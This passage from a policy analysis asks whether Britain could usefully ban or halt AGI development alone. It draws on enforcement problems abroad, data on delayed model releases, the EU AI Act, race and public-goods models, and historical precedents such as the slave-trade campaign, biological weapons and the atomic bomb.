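The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of MPs and peers chaired by Sobel, had also called for legislation two months earlier. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), it asked for a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses of AI. It complained that the law doesn't target the companies that create AI systems, and that these companies can pass liability on to the less powerful organisations that deploy them. A ban on uses would be easier to enforce than a ban on superintelligence, because the user is often in Britain, but it would still let developers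 build systems with any capability.

Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported that in early October the government was struggling to agree on how strict the rules should be and which risks they should address. The government normally replies to select committee reports within two months, so its response to *Guardrails for growth* should come by mid-January 2027.

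### Enforcing a British order in California

Parliament can pass a law about what happens in Texas, but British inspectors would need permission from the company or the US government to enter a data centre there. Without that permission, Britain couldn't check whether a training run was under way, let alone stop it.

The UK could fine an American company and seize its money and property in Britain, but American courts generally refuse to collect penalties for foreign governments. In 2022 the Information Commissioner fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company with no British office, £7.5 million for collecting pictures of people in the UK. The two sides were still disputing his jurisdiction in court in October 2025, when a tribunal ruled that he had it. That same month the media regulator, Ofcom, fined the American message board 4chan £20,000, after 4chan had already sued Ofcom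 in an American court.

Frontier developers are much easier to fine than 4chan, since they have staff, offices and paying customers in London. They also have more to lose from a public dispute with a government. But a developer can leave the UK, which limits what Britain can ask for.

A rough calculation shows where the limit might be. Suppose Britain provides a share *u* of a developer's revenue, and a British rule would delay the worldwide release of a new model. During the delay, the developer loses a share *l* of its worldwide sales, because some customers go to rivals. Complying is cheaper than giving up the British market for a year if the delay in days is less than:

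*d* = 365 × *u* / *l*

Britain produces a little over 3% of the world's economic output, so assume that it provides 3% of the developer's revenue. If a delay costs the developer a tenth of its sales while it lasts, leaving the British market becomes cheaper than accepting the delay after about 110 days. If the delay costs half its sales, the limit is 22 days. The EU produces about a sixth of world output, so the limits there are about 600 and 120 days.

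These numbers are only illustrative. Britain might matter more to a developer than its share of the world economy suggests, and a company might leave on principle or because it feared other countries would copy the rule. Still, on these figures, Britain could reasonably ask for a few weeks of testing before release, but it could not expect a developer to give up AGI to keep 3% of its revenue, especially if the developer thought AGI would be worth more than everything it sold today.

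The calculation also assumes that the developer has to treat every country alike, but often it can satisfy one country and change nothing elsewhere. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service about four weeks later with clearer privacy notices, an age check and a form for people who objected to the use of their data in training, but it did not have to retrain the model. In January 2026, after an outcry over sexualised images of real people made with Grok, X restricted Grok's image feature, but some of the restrictions applied only in countries where such images are illegal.

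### What the delayed releases show

The best evidence on how regulation affects British access to models is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers compared release dates in the EU and the UK with those in the United States, then used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each difference. The companies delayed or withheld 7% of the releases in the UK (about 26) and 11% in the EU (about 41).

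The researchers counted 68 cases across the two markets and tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation. Nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of compute or missing language support. Data protection law was the main regulatory obstacle, particularly where companies had trained on personal data. Models that handled images, audio or video were affected more than text models. Meta was the most affected company, delaying or withholding about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK.

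None of these delays kept the UK from a model while that model ranked first on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, though software developers there could use the model from the start. In the first five months of 2026, no publicly released model came late to either market.

Delays may be a sign of a regulator's weakness, because a company that withholds a model from Britain has decided that the British market isn't worth the trouble of complying. If a regulator persuaded a company to make a model safer before releasing it everywhere on the same day, the study would record no delay. A worldwide delay wouldn't show up either, because the study measures delays relative to the United States. The 7% is therefore some evidence of what British users lose through regulation, but very little evidence of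 whether regulation changes how companies build AI.

### The EU's larger market

The EU has gone further than any proposal the British government has made. Its AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. These developers must evaluate their models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater, and can order it to withdraw a model from the European market.

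*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers rules in twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. Of these, only the EU places a binding duty on a model's developer to evaluate it. Only 22% of the provisions found were in binding law, and bans were nearly four times as likely to address how a system is used as what it can do.

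Whether the Act changes models outside Europe is disputed. European data protection law spread because companies rebuilt their data systems to comply and saw no point in keeping a weaker version for everyone else. Schwab and colleagues describe Christoph's argument that AI is different because a company can sell the same model everywhere and write the extra risk assessments only for Europe, which costs little compared with building the model. But Iradukunda argues that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for these models apply to the model itself, and that making a separate version for each market would be costly, so companies that sign the code end up following it worldwide.

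Whether an EU rule changes AI development abroad depends on what it requires. A duty to publish a document won't change what a company does in the United States, but a duty to remove a dangerous capability during training might, because the company would rather train one model than two. The Grok case shows that companies can also add a filter for particular countries, and they will do so where the law lets them. The EU could require measures that a filter can't satisfy, and its market is probably large enough that developers would comply.

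The GovAI study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release, but this result is not yet conclusive. The rules for general-purpose models took effect only in August 2025, and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, after the study's data ended. Anton Leicht, whose critique Schwab and colleagues set out to test, thinks enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile and that countries without such developers should focus on how people use AI. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, describes a more hopeful scenario in which developers of open models release them more responsibly, partly to keep access to the European market.

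UK rules that matched the EU's would cost developers little extra, but would change little that the EU hadn't changed already. If the UK set stricter rules, its only leverage would be access to the British market. Even the EU's powers apply mainly to models that a company puts on the European market, so a developer that kept its most powerful system for its own use in California could largely avoid them.

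### Cost and scrutiny

Critics of the cyber clause think it could hurt Britain more than it hurts the developers. Smith points out that Britain has no developer of general-purpose models and depends on American and Chinese ones. It needs the best models quickly, especially for cybersecurity. In the week she wrote, someone had used OpenAI's tools to find a vulnerability in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. If new rules delay a model's release in Britain, attackers elsewhere may get it before British defenders do. She cites the 7% figure as evidence that regulation is already slowing access.

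The details of that figure weaken her case. The delays mostly came from data protection law, never deprived Britain of the top-ranked model, and had stopped by early 2026. The worst interruption that year came from American export controls, which no British rule could have prevented. On the other hand, the EU and the UK have broadly similar data protection laws, and the researchers think the EU had more delays partly because it enforced them more aggressively. The difference was about 15 releases in eight years, which is a modest sacrifice for safety rules that work but not worth making for rules that only produce paperwork.

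Her complaint about scrutiny is stronger. The cyber bill had been in Parliament for eleven months when the AI clause appeared, and the Commons had finished examining the bill four months earlier. Smith expected a single day of debate to be the only real chance to examine the clause. The government can reply that AI threats are moving too fast for a separate bill and that it will consult industry before the detailed rules take effect. But ministers would write the rules that decide which foreign developers Britain can inspect, and they would do so through secondary legislation. Parliament generally can't amend such legislation, only accept or reject it, and the Commons last rejected an instrument of this kind in 1979. The dedicated AI bill that the Joint Committee on Human Rights wants would give MPs a chance to change the rules, though it could easily take a year to pass.

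## If the UK stopped alone, would development elsewhere slow down?

If Parliament passed the superintelligence bill and every developer in Britain obeyed it, development elsewhere would probably continue at almost the same speed. The government made a similar argument in September 2026, when it rejected calls for an emergency AI "kill switch". It said that blocking dangerous models in Britain would do little if people could still get or build the same systems elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report. Economists have studied this kind of problem in other fields for decades, and their work helps show when one country's restraint has little effect and when other countries might follow it.

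### Why one holdout is enough

Peace and a stable climate are public goods, which means that no country can keep others from benefiting and one country's benefit leaves no less for the rest. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) suggests that the safe development of advanced AI might be another. Countries tend to supply too little of such goods because each can benefit from the others' efforts without contributing.

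How much one country can achieve depends on how different countries' efforts combine. Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) described "weakest-link" goods, whose supply equals the smallest contribution anyone makes. Scott Barrett gives disease eradication as an example in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). As long as smallpox survived in any country, it threatened all the others.

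A worldwide halt to AGI works in a similar way. If Britain, France and Canada all stop and one American company doesn't, the world may still get AGI. Unlike a disease, AGI can only come from a few places, so the weakest link is the least restrained developer with enough chips, money and people to succeed. In late 2026 all the likely candidates were American or Chinese companies, and Britain can't make up for their lack of restraint by being more restrained itself.

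Countries' contributions to slowing AGI add up, as their cuts to greenhouse gas emissions do. Every chip that Britain took out of use would add to the delay, but even the upper estimate of Britain's share comes to only about 14 days. Some other goods need only one supplier. American research, for example, produced polio vaccines that now protect people all over the world. Similarly, if a London lab discovered and published a reliable way to keep AI under human control, developers anywhere could use it. A British halt that also ended safety research on powerful models might therefore do the world more harm than good.

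The comparison with smallpox also fails because the last country with the disease had a strong incentive to get rid of it, so that it could stop vaccinating, whereas the last country still building AGI might expect to have the technology to itself. In addition, everyone wanted to be free of smallpox, but many people want AGI. Anomaly (2009), in *Book Review*, raised a similar objection to Barrett's claim that a ban on therapeutic cloning was a global public good, because it was unclear how many people wanted the ban.

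### The unilateralist's curse

Somebody might go ahead out of greed or rivalry, but Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that it can also happen when everyone wants what is best for the world. Suppose several developers could each build AGI alone, and each estimates whether it would do more good than harm. Their estimates contain random errors. If AGI would in fact be harmful, most of the developers may realise this, but one of them could still build it after wrongly judging it beneficial.

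If each developer has a probability *p* of making this mistake, the probability that at least one of *N* developers makes it is:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*^

Bostrom and colleagues consider a project whose harm is as large as the typical error in people's estimates (one standard deviation of a bell curve). Each developer then has about a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the project beneficial. The chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50% with four developers and 85% with eleven, the number of leading American and Chinese developers that Epoch AI names. If one of the eleven stopped, the chance would fall to 82%. If all five American companies stopped, it would still be 65% because of the six Chinese ones.

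The formula assumes that developers' errors are independent, but developers read the same research and hire one another's staff, so they will often be wrong together, and their number matters less than the formula implies. Commercial pressure raises the risk again, because a company that expects to make a fortune from AGI needs less persuading that AGI is good for the world. National laws don't remove the problem either, because, as Bostrom and colleagues point out, the decision then passes to whichever country judges the project most favourably.

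The online essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends people who act alone, and Bostrom and colleagues concede that history offers some support. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, although most of his colleagues with access would presumably have objected. But Bostrom and colleagues add that people may remember the mavericks who were right better than those who were wrong. Acting alone is also easier to defend when others can correct a mistake, which may not be possible with AGI. The curse can also lead a country to do harm by wrongly vetoing something good, but this is no argument against a British halt because Britain has no veto over AGI.

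### What happens to a race when one team leaves?

Developers decide whether to build AGI and how carefully to do it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which precautions slow developers down.

Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *µ*. It chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds AGI first. That AGI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

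Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning would be worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up, and letting the leader win would be worth *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up has no reason to compete if *s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. If Δ < *e*, the leader therefore sets its safety at Δ/*e*, and the probability of disaster is 1 − Δ/*e*. If Δ ≥ *e*, the leader sets its safety at 1, and the probability of disaster is zero.

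Take four teams with capabilities of 1.00 (A), 0.85 (B), 0.80 (C) and 0.30 (D), and set enmity at 0.5.

| Team that withdraws | Gap between the top two | Winner's safety | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.3 | 70% |
| D or C | 0.15 | 0.3 | 70% |
| B | 0.20 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A | 0.05 | 0.1 | 90% |

These percentages only illustrate the mechanism. D's departure changes nothing because D is so far behind. C's departure also changes nothing, even though C is close to the front. If B leaves, A can be more careful. If A leaves, B and C are almost level and both become less careful. But a leader's withdrawal can also help. If C's capability were only 0.50, A's departure would leave B well ahead and reduce the probability of disaster to 30%.

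Removing one team has a modest effect on average. With *e* and *µ* both set to 1, going from five teams to four lowers the probability of disaster from 83% to 80%. If the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, the probability falls from 80% to 75%. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race was safer when teams lacked this information.

Britain has no frontier team of its own, but a halt there would weaken Google's by taking away its London staff. In the model, this would not change how careful the winner is if Google were third or lower. If Google were second, the leader could take more care. If it were first, its rivals would catch up and the race would become more dangerous. Google's rank can change with each new release, so ministers couldn't be sure in advance which of these effects a halt would have.

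The model leaves out time, but a few weeks' delay might help safety researchers even if the winner were no more careful. It also assumes that a team's capability vanishes when it withdraws, but its people and chips may go to a competitor. If B left and enough of its staff joined C to raise C's capability to 0.95, the probability of disaster would be 90% instead of 60%.

### Where the work would go

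Displacement is a familiar problem in environmental policy. When some countries cut pollution, Barrett explains, their industries' costs rise, production shifts abroad and other countries pollute more. If Britain stopped its AI development and a fraction *L* of it resumed elsewhere, only 1 − *L* of the reduction would remain. At *L* = 80%, the 14-day delay would shrink to about three days. The figure for AI is unknown, but it could easily be that high.

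Staff are the slowest to move because they have families and mortgages, but a multinational can transfer many of them quickly. An American L-1 visa lets a company bring over a manager or specialist who has worked for it abroad for a year, and DeepMind also has offices in Zurich and Paris. Some researchers would stay in Britain and work on AI that the law still allowed. But those most committed to building AGI would be the most likely to leave, so the number of people who left would understate how much AGI research had moved.

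Companies can relocate a project faster than its staff. If Google moved the leadership of a training run from London to California to avoid the ban, the chips could stay where they were. But London staff would also have to stop doing a substantial part of the work, which would disrupt the project for some months, particularly if they understood the code best.

New chips would go to other buyers, as they would if Britain refused to host data centres. Old chips could also go abroad. The draft bill would have courts confiscate a convicted developer's hardware, but a company that stopped in time would keep its chips and could sell them. It would want to sell quickly, before a newer generation reduced their value. Britain could restrict such exports, or buy the chips and use them for medical research, but either would require a further decision and possibly a lot of public money.

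Even if nobody in Britain was developing AI, people there could still download foreign open-weight models and improve them. A domestic halt would therefore become harder to police over time. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10,000 chips to develop today, and better methods cut that number by two-thirds each year. After four years it would take about 120 chips, and inspectors would have to look for small clusters instead of a few huge data centres.

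### The case for going first

In his RUSI commentary, Lord Browne presents a British ban as the start of a campaign for a global one, and Figueiredo reports that Sobel's bill has the same purpose. Leading by example is therefore meant to persuade other countries, and whether it can work depends on why they are building AGI now.

Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 10, a race between both sides at 4, and holding back while its rival races at 0. If it valued racing alone at 12, it would race whatever the rival did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the UK's example of stopping would only make racing more attractive. If it valued racing alone at 8, perhaps because it feared losing control of its own AGI, it would hold back as long as it trusted the rival to do the same. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) calls this a problem of assurance. The UK's example can help in this case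 because it may supply the missing trust.

Britain's example would mainly reassure other countries about Britain, and Washington is worried about Beijing. In a weakest-link game, each player's best reply is to match the lowest contribution, according to *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025). If China expects the United States to race, British restraint doesn't change China's best reply. An American halt would be much more informative. A great power may also be able to provide some safety alone, according to *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, though acting without coordination could still intensify the race.

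Experiments offer some support for leading by example. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, had players contribute in sequence and found the least free-riding when the lowest contribution decided the result, known as the weakest-link rule. People presumably contribute more readily when they can see that holding back would waste everyone else's effort. However, Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024), in *One bad apple spoils the barrel*, found that weakest-link groups did especially badly when nobody knew exactly how much they had to contribute to succeed. The same uncertainty is a problem for AI, because nobody knows exactly how capable a system must be to be dangerous. A British ban would be easier to copy if it came with a clear technical limit.

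Public pressure may also produce more promises than action. Barrett and a colleague tested a game modelled on the Paris climate agreement, in which players could name and shame those who did too little. Players set higher goals and made bigger pledges under this pressure but contributed barely more than they would have without it, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. A law is a stronger commitment than a pledge in a game, but a foreign government could praise Britain's law without passing its own.

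Britain could also show that rules are workable. Other governments may hesitate because they doubt that anyone can define a dangerous training run or inspect one without stealing trade secrets. A country that had done both for two years could share its methods and what it had learned from its mistakes. But Britain would need substantial AI work to regulate. If DeepMind moved its riskiest work abroad as soon as the law took effect, inspectors would learn little about AGI.

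A ban might also change public opinion by making an idea that seems extreme look like something a respectable government does. It would have to influence American voters in particular, who would probably want evidence of danger as well as a British precedent. The evidence so far doesn't show Britain leading. American lawmakers drafted the bill that Perrigo described without waiting for Parliament to pass one.

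The only benefit the UK could get without cooperation from other countries is that dangerous AI development would not happen in Britain. Spies trying to steal a powerful model would have less reason to target the country, and a badly supervised experiment could not begin in a British lab. But this would protect Britain only from harms that stay near their source, and an escaped AI or an engineered disease would spread.

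Finally, a halt might give Britain more credibility in talks, since it would be asking others to do what it had already done. In September 2026, Lord Goldsmith asked what discussions ministers were holding with other governments about regulating superintelligence. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), mentioned shared research and Britain's chairmanship of an international network for testing AI, but no talks about binding limits.

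A British ban would be credible only if it survived a change of government and covered something Britain could build. A country with no frontier developer gives up little by forgoing superintelligence. An unconditional halt would also give away a concession that Britain might have traded for something.

A conditional law could avoid some of these problems. Barrett imagines a treaty in which the United States and Canada each agree to stop polluting the Great Lakes, but only if the other ratifies and complies. Parliament could similarly pass a ban that took effect once the United States and China adopted equivalent ones. This would show that Britain was ready to stop and leave it something to bargain with, and Britain would lose much less if nobody followed. But it wouldn't stop development in Britain in the meantime, so someone who thinks AGI is only a year or two away may find it far too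 slow.

### What a halt would cost Britain

The most obvious cost of stopping alone would be slower growth. *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom*, an International Monetary Fund paper by Bellon, Deb and colleagues, treats developing AI and spreading its use as separate problems. Britain would lose some well-paid jobs, investment and tax revenue if it stopped building AGI but kept using foreign models, and it would lose much more if it also refused to use them. For example, if AI added half a percentage point to growth each year, the British economy would be about 2.5% smaller after five years without it, or roughly £75 billion a year.

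In *UK Technology Secretary overlooks risks posed by AI*, the campaign group PauseAI replies that a pause should cover only the most powerful systems and would not affect narrow ones, such as those that help doctors diagnose disease. Limiting the pause this way would reduce the harm to Britain but not remove it, because many businesses use general-purpose models. PauseAI also says it wants an international agreement, not "a unilateral halt while other countries race ahead", so it doesn't dispute Kendall's point that Britain would lose out by stopping alone.

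Britain might also lose access to foreign AI. American companies could stop showing AISI their models before release, or an American government could punish Britain for driving out American investment. Advocates of a halt can answer that Britain's access is already insecure, as the American export controls in June showed. The controls came within three days of Claude Fable 5's public release, according to DWF's *AI safety and sovereignty*, and Britain had done nothing to provoke them. But a halt would make Britain more dependent on foreign suppliers. Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, partly because the United States could deny it access to GPS. If Britain had banned AGI development, it could not build its own AGI for the same reason.

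The security objection is harder to answer. Many governments expect AGI to give whoever builds it first an advantage that rivals can't match, and Chatham House reports that critics of proposals to slow down often raise this fear. Britain won't win that race, but its researchers may help the United States stay ahead of China. If a halt sent them to California, Britain would lose them but the American lead would be safe. If they left the field instead, the lead might shrink slightly, and a smaller lead makes everyone less careful, according to the race model.

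Advocates have two answers. Browne argues that no state has an interest in anyone building superintelligence, so helping an ally build it first does not make Britain safe. This is persuasive if nobody can control such a system, but much less so if the first developer can. The second answer is that Britain can protect itself more cheaply in other ways. Researchers at the University of Surrey argue that a pound spent on basic security for critical infrastructure currently buys more protection than a pound spent on training an advanced model. They say that AI finds and exploits existing weaknesses faster but can't yet find new ways into a well-defended network. The PHP vulnerability that someone found with OpenAI's tools in October suggests that this limit may not last. Britain would need access to the best models to fix such flaws quickly, and it could still buy that access if its halt covered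 only development.

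## What do past attempts to hold back a technology show?

Britain gave up a valuable trade on its own when Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807, and it then tried to make the rest of the world follow. Governments have since tried to hold back biological weapons, the atomic bomb and the flow of Western technology to the Soviet bloc. None of these cases closely resembles AGI, but each gives some evidence about when other countries accept restraint and how much a smaller partner can influence a larger one.

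### The Atlantic slave trade

Britain's campaign against the slave trade is the main case of one state bearing a large cost to change what others did, though the trade was a practice rather than a technology. Britain had a far bigger share of the slave trade than it has of AI. British ships carried 52% of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805, according to *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999), and the British expected other countries to follow them quickly. Most promised to. The United States banned slave imports in 1808, and France, Spain, Portugal and Brazil agreed in principle to end the trade between 1815 and 1826. But their enforcement was weak, and a slaver could escape British patrols by raising another country's flag. Traders still shipped an average of 525,000 people a decade across the Atlantic from 1811 to 1850.

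Much of Britain's lost business went to its competitors. In the 35 years after abolition, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled. Anyone who wants Britain to stop AI development first should worry about displacement on this scale.

Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the campaign against the slave trade cost Britain 1.78% of its national income a year from 1808 to 1867, equivalent to more than £50 billion a year in today's economy. About 5,000 Britons also died, mostly from disease. The navy, the diplomats and the courts accounted for only 0.05 percentage points of the 1.78. Most of the rest came from lost trade and higher sugar prices. The total is less certain than a record of naval spending would be, because it depends on an estimate of what Britain's income would have been if it had kept trading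 slaves. A halt to AGI would probably also cost far more in lost business than in inspections.

Britain's campaign against the slave trade relied on the strongest navy in the world, but for a long time that was not enough. In 1817 a British court ruled that the navy could not search foreign ships in peacetime without a treaty. Britain spent the next two decades collecting such treaties, and its patrols stopped only about 10% of the traffic, according to an estimate cited in *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* (2012). In 1839 Parliament authorised the navy to search Portuguese ships without Portugal's agreement, and in 1845 it did the same for Brazilian ships. In June 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships. Brazil's government began to abolish the trade within weeks, and by 1853 it had almost disappeared there. Cuba, the last large importer, banned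 the trade in 1867.

Britain could impose its campaign against the slave trade on Portugal and Brazil, but not on its equals. It claimed a right to check ships flying the American flag in 1841, then backed down after fierce opposition. In 1858 it began seizing slave ships in Cuban waters, but withdrew after another hostile American reaction. The United States accepted mutual searches only in 1862, during its civil war. France had accepted them in 1831, but French anger at the seizure of French ships forced Britain to suspend the arrangement in 1845. To control AGI, Britain would have to influence the United States and China, and it has no modern equivalent of the naval power it had then.

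Historians disagree about how much the navy achieved. Niall Ferguson writes that Britain simply sent a gunboat and Brazil passed a law. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* calls this deeply misleading, because Brazil had already outlawed the trade in 1831, to no effect. By 1850 the Brazilian state was strong enough to enforce a ban, planters were deep in debt to the Portuguese slave traders, and ministers expected a war with Argentina and did not want Britain as an enemy in it. Kaufmann and Pape, by contrast, attribute about 80% of the trade's elimination to Britain's direct efforts. Brazil acted so soon after the attacks that the timing gives their view some support. But British ships could not police the whole Brazilian coast indefinitely, and the ban lasted because Brazil's government enforced it.

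Scholars disagree about why Britain persisted. Eric Williams argued in 1944 that the sugar colonies were already in decline and that abolition suited British capitalism, a view that Kaufmann and Pape regard as discredited. They emphasise party politics. Protestants outside the Church of England cared intensely about slavery, and their votes could decide elections between two evenly matched parties. A study of parliamentary votes on ending the patrols, described in Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), found that MPs supported the patrols mainly because they opposed the slave trade on principle. The last two explanations are compatible, because a committed minority has most influence when elections are close. Even so, by 1850 many MPs wanted to end the patrols, and the Commons voted to continue them by only 232 to 154. A British ban on AGI would need supporters who stayed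 just as committed while other countries profited from AI.

### Biological weapons

Biological weapons are a more hopeful precedent in one respect, because a great power gave them up voluntarily. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned their use in war but let countries make and keep them. On 10 July 1969 a British minister, Fred Mulley, presented a draft convention in Geneva. CBW Events, a chronology of chemical and biological warfare, reproduces the draft. The government explained in Hansard's *Chemical and Biological Warfare* that the convention would ban production and possession as well as use. Britain had ended its own offensive programme in the 1950s, so it had little to give up. That November, President Nixon announced that the United States would renounce biological weapons and destroy its stocks.

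The usual explanation for Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons is that they weren't much use. They act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the side that releases them, and the United States already had nuclear weapons. *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, disputes part of this. Secret American field trials had shown that germs could kill on a huge scale, and the review suggests that the US government feared poorer countries would acquire them as a cheap way to counter its nuclear arsenal. If so, Nixon's announcement was meant to mislead those countries into thinking the weapons weren't worth having. The review adds that he was under heavy criticism for using toxic herbicides in Vietnam.

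Both explanations make the decision a poor guide to AGI. If the weapons were useless, the United States gave up little. If they were effective, it gave them up because it had something better and wanted to stop weaker countries from catching up. Nobody has a substitute for AGI that would make it as easy to give up, and AGI also has enormous commercial value, which anthrax bombs did not.

The treaty came from a compromise with Moscow. A British minister told Parliament in November 1971 that the final draft came from a Soviet redraft tabled that March (Hansard, 1971). Britain's version had explicitly banned use and included a procedure for complaints about use that involved the UN Secretary-General. The Soviet version had neither, though British negotiators won some changes to its wording. The convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, with no system of inspections. Britain's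 complaints procedure would not have filled this gap, because a country could have built a secret arsenal without using it.

In the early 1970s, while officially supporting the ban on biological weapons, the Soviet Union founded Biopreparat, an organisation that made them under the cover of a civilian pharmaceutical industry and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later recalled that he and his colleagues hadn't believed Nixon's announcement that the United States would end its own programme, and assumed the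 Americans were still making weapons in secret. The American programme really had ended, but without inspections Washington had no good way to prove it.

AGI development would in some ways be easier to detect than a biological weapons programme. A factory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes biological weapons, whereas a frontier data centre uses as much power as a city. But satellite images can't show whether the chips inside are training a forbidden model or serving customers, and inspectors who went in to find out might learn valuable trade secrets. The United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001, partly for that reason, and AI developers would probably raise the same objection.

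The convention still helped. Most of its members seem to have obeyed it, and no government today openly defends having biological weapons. Compliance by most members may be enough when a few violators can do only limited damage, but it is much less reassuring for a halt to AGI, which one secret programme could defeat.

### The atomic bomb

Britain was briefly ahead in developing an atomic bomb. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, calculated that a bomb might be small enough for an aircraft to carry. A British committee concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible, and its report helped persuade the Americans to build one. President Roosevelt suggested a joint project that October, but the British hesitated, partly because they thought they were ahead. By early 1943 the Americans were far ahead and had stopped sharing most of their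 work. That February, Churchill had to ask for cooperation to resume, according to the US State Department's *List of papers*.

Churchill got an agreement in Quebec that August. Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* shows that Britain and the United States promised never to use the bomb against each other, to use it against anyone else only with each other's consent, and to share information with third parties only if both agreed. On paper, this gave Britain a veto over the bomb's use. In return for access, Churchill let the US President decide what commercial benefits Britain would receive after the war. The veto came up once, in July 1945, when Britain consented with little debate to the bombing of Japan.

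Britain's other rights faded soon after the war. In November 1945 President Truman, British prime minister Clement Attlee and the Canadian prime minister signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation". Attlee then asked for help building plutonium plants. Truman replied that the words covered only basic science and that nobody had told him otherwise when he signed, according to *Background information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum by Arneson. Attlee could also point to a 1944 agreement in which Roosevelt had promised full collaboration after the war, but the Americans had misfiled their copy and could not find it.

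In August 1946, the US Atomic Energy Act, known as the McMahon Act, cut off almost all sharing of nuclear secrets, even with Britain. Roosevelt's promise to Churchill in the Quebec Agreement did not protect Britain from the new law. The two leaders had kept the agreement secret, and most members of Congress knew nothing about it when they passed the Act.

Britain still had uranium that the Americans wanted. Under a July 1946 arrangement, the two countries split new supplies equally. Ore piled up in Britain, which didn't yet need it, while the American programme ran short. In November 1947 the Americans reopened negotiations to gain access to this stockpile and a larger share of the ore from the Belgian Congo. The deal of January 1948 gave them most of the available uranium. It also replaced the Quebec Agreement and so ended Britain's veto. Britain received information in nine areas, but less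 than it wanted, and the McMahon Act still limited what the Americans could share.

Britain felt the loss of the veto less than three years later. In November 1950 Truman told reporters that the use of the atomic bomb in Korea was under consideration. Attlee flew to Washington in alarm and came home with a statement that Truman hoped to keep him informed.

The partnership resumed only after Britain had built its own atomic bomb, in 1952, and hydrogen bomb, in 1957. What several British scientists had learned on the American project during the war made this easier. William Penney, who led the British effort, had been at Los Alamos. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 also made Washington keener to pool resources with its allies. In 1958 Congress allowed the government to share weapon designs, but only with allies that had already made substantial progress. Britain qualified, and the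 two countries signed an agreement that July, twelve years after the earlier partnership had ended.

A junior partner's rights therefore depended largely on what it could still withhold. Britain got good terms when the Americans wanted its scientists, its ore or its help against Moscow, and bad terms when they needed nothing from it. If Britain negotiated a veto over American AGI today, a president could ignore it once the system worked, unless running the system depended on something Britain could withhold. A public treaty ratified by the US Senate would be a little harder to ignore than the secret Quebec Agreement was, although presidents have withdrawn from treaties.

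AGI also differs from the bomb in that some of the people building it already work in London, which might help Britain. In the 1940s, British scientists had to bring what they knew about the bomb home from America.

American secrecy didn't stop nuclear weapons from spreading. The McMahon Act, which restricted the sharing of American nuclear information, mostly held back Britain, an ally. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, helped by spies including Klaus Fuchs, a member of the British team at Los Alamos.

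### The Cold War technology embargo

CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, was a more ambitious attempt by allies to hold back a rival. It began work in January 1950 with seven members, including the United States and Britain, and grew to fifteen by 1953. It was based in Paris and kept lists of weapons, nuclear materials and civilian goods with military uses that members agreed not to sell to communist countries without permission. Decisions had to be unanimous, so any member could block a sale or a new restriction.

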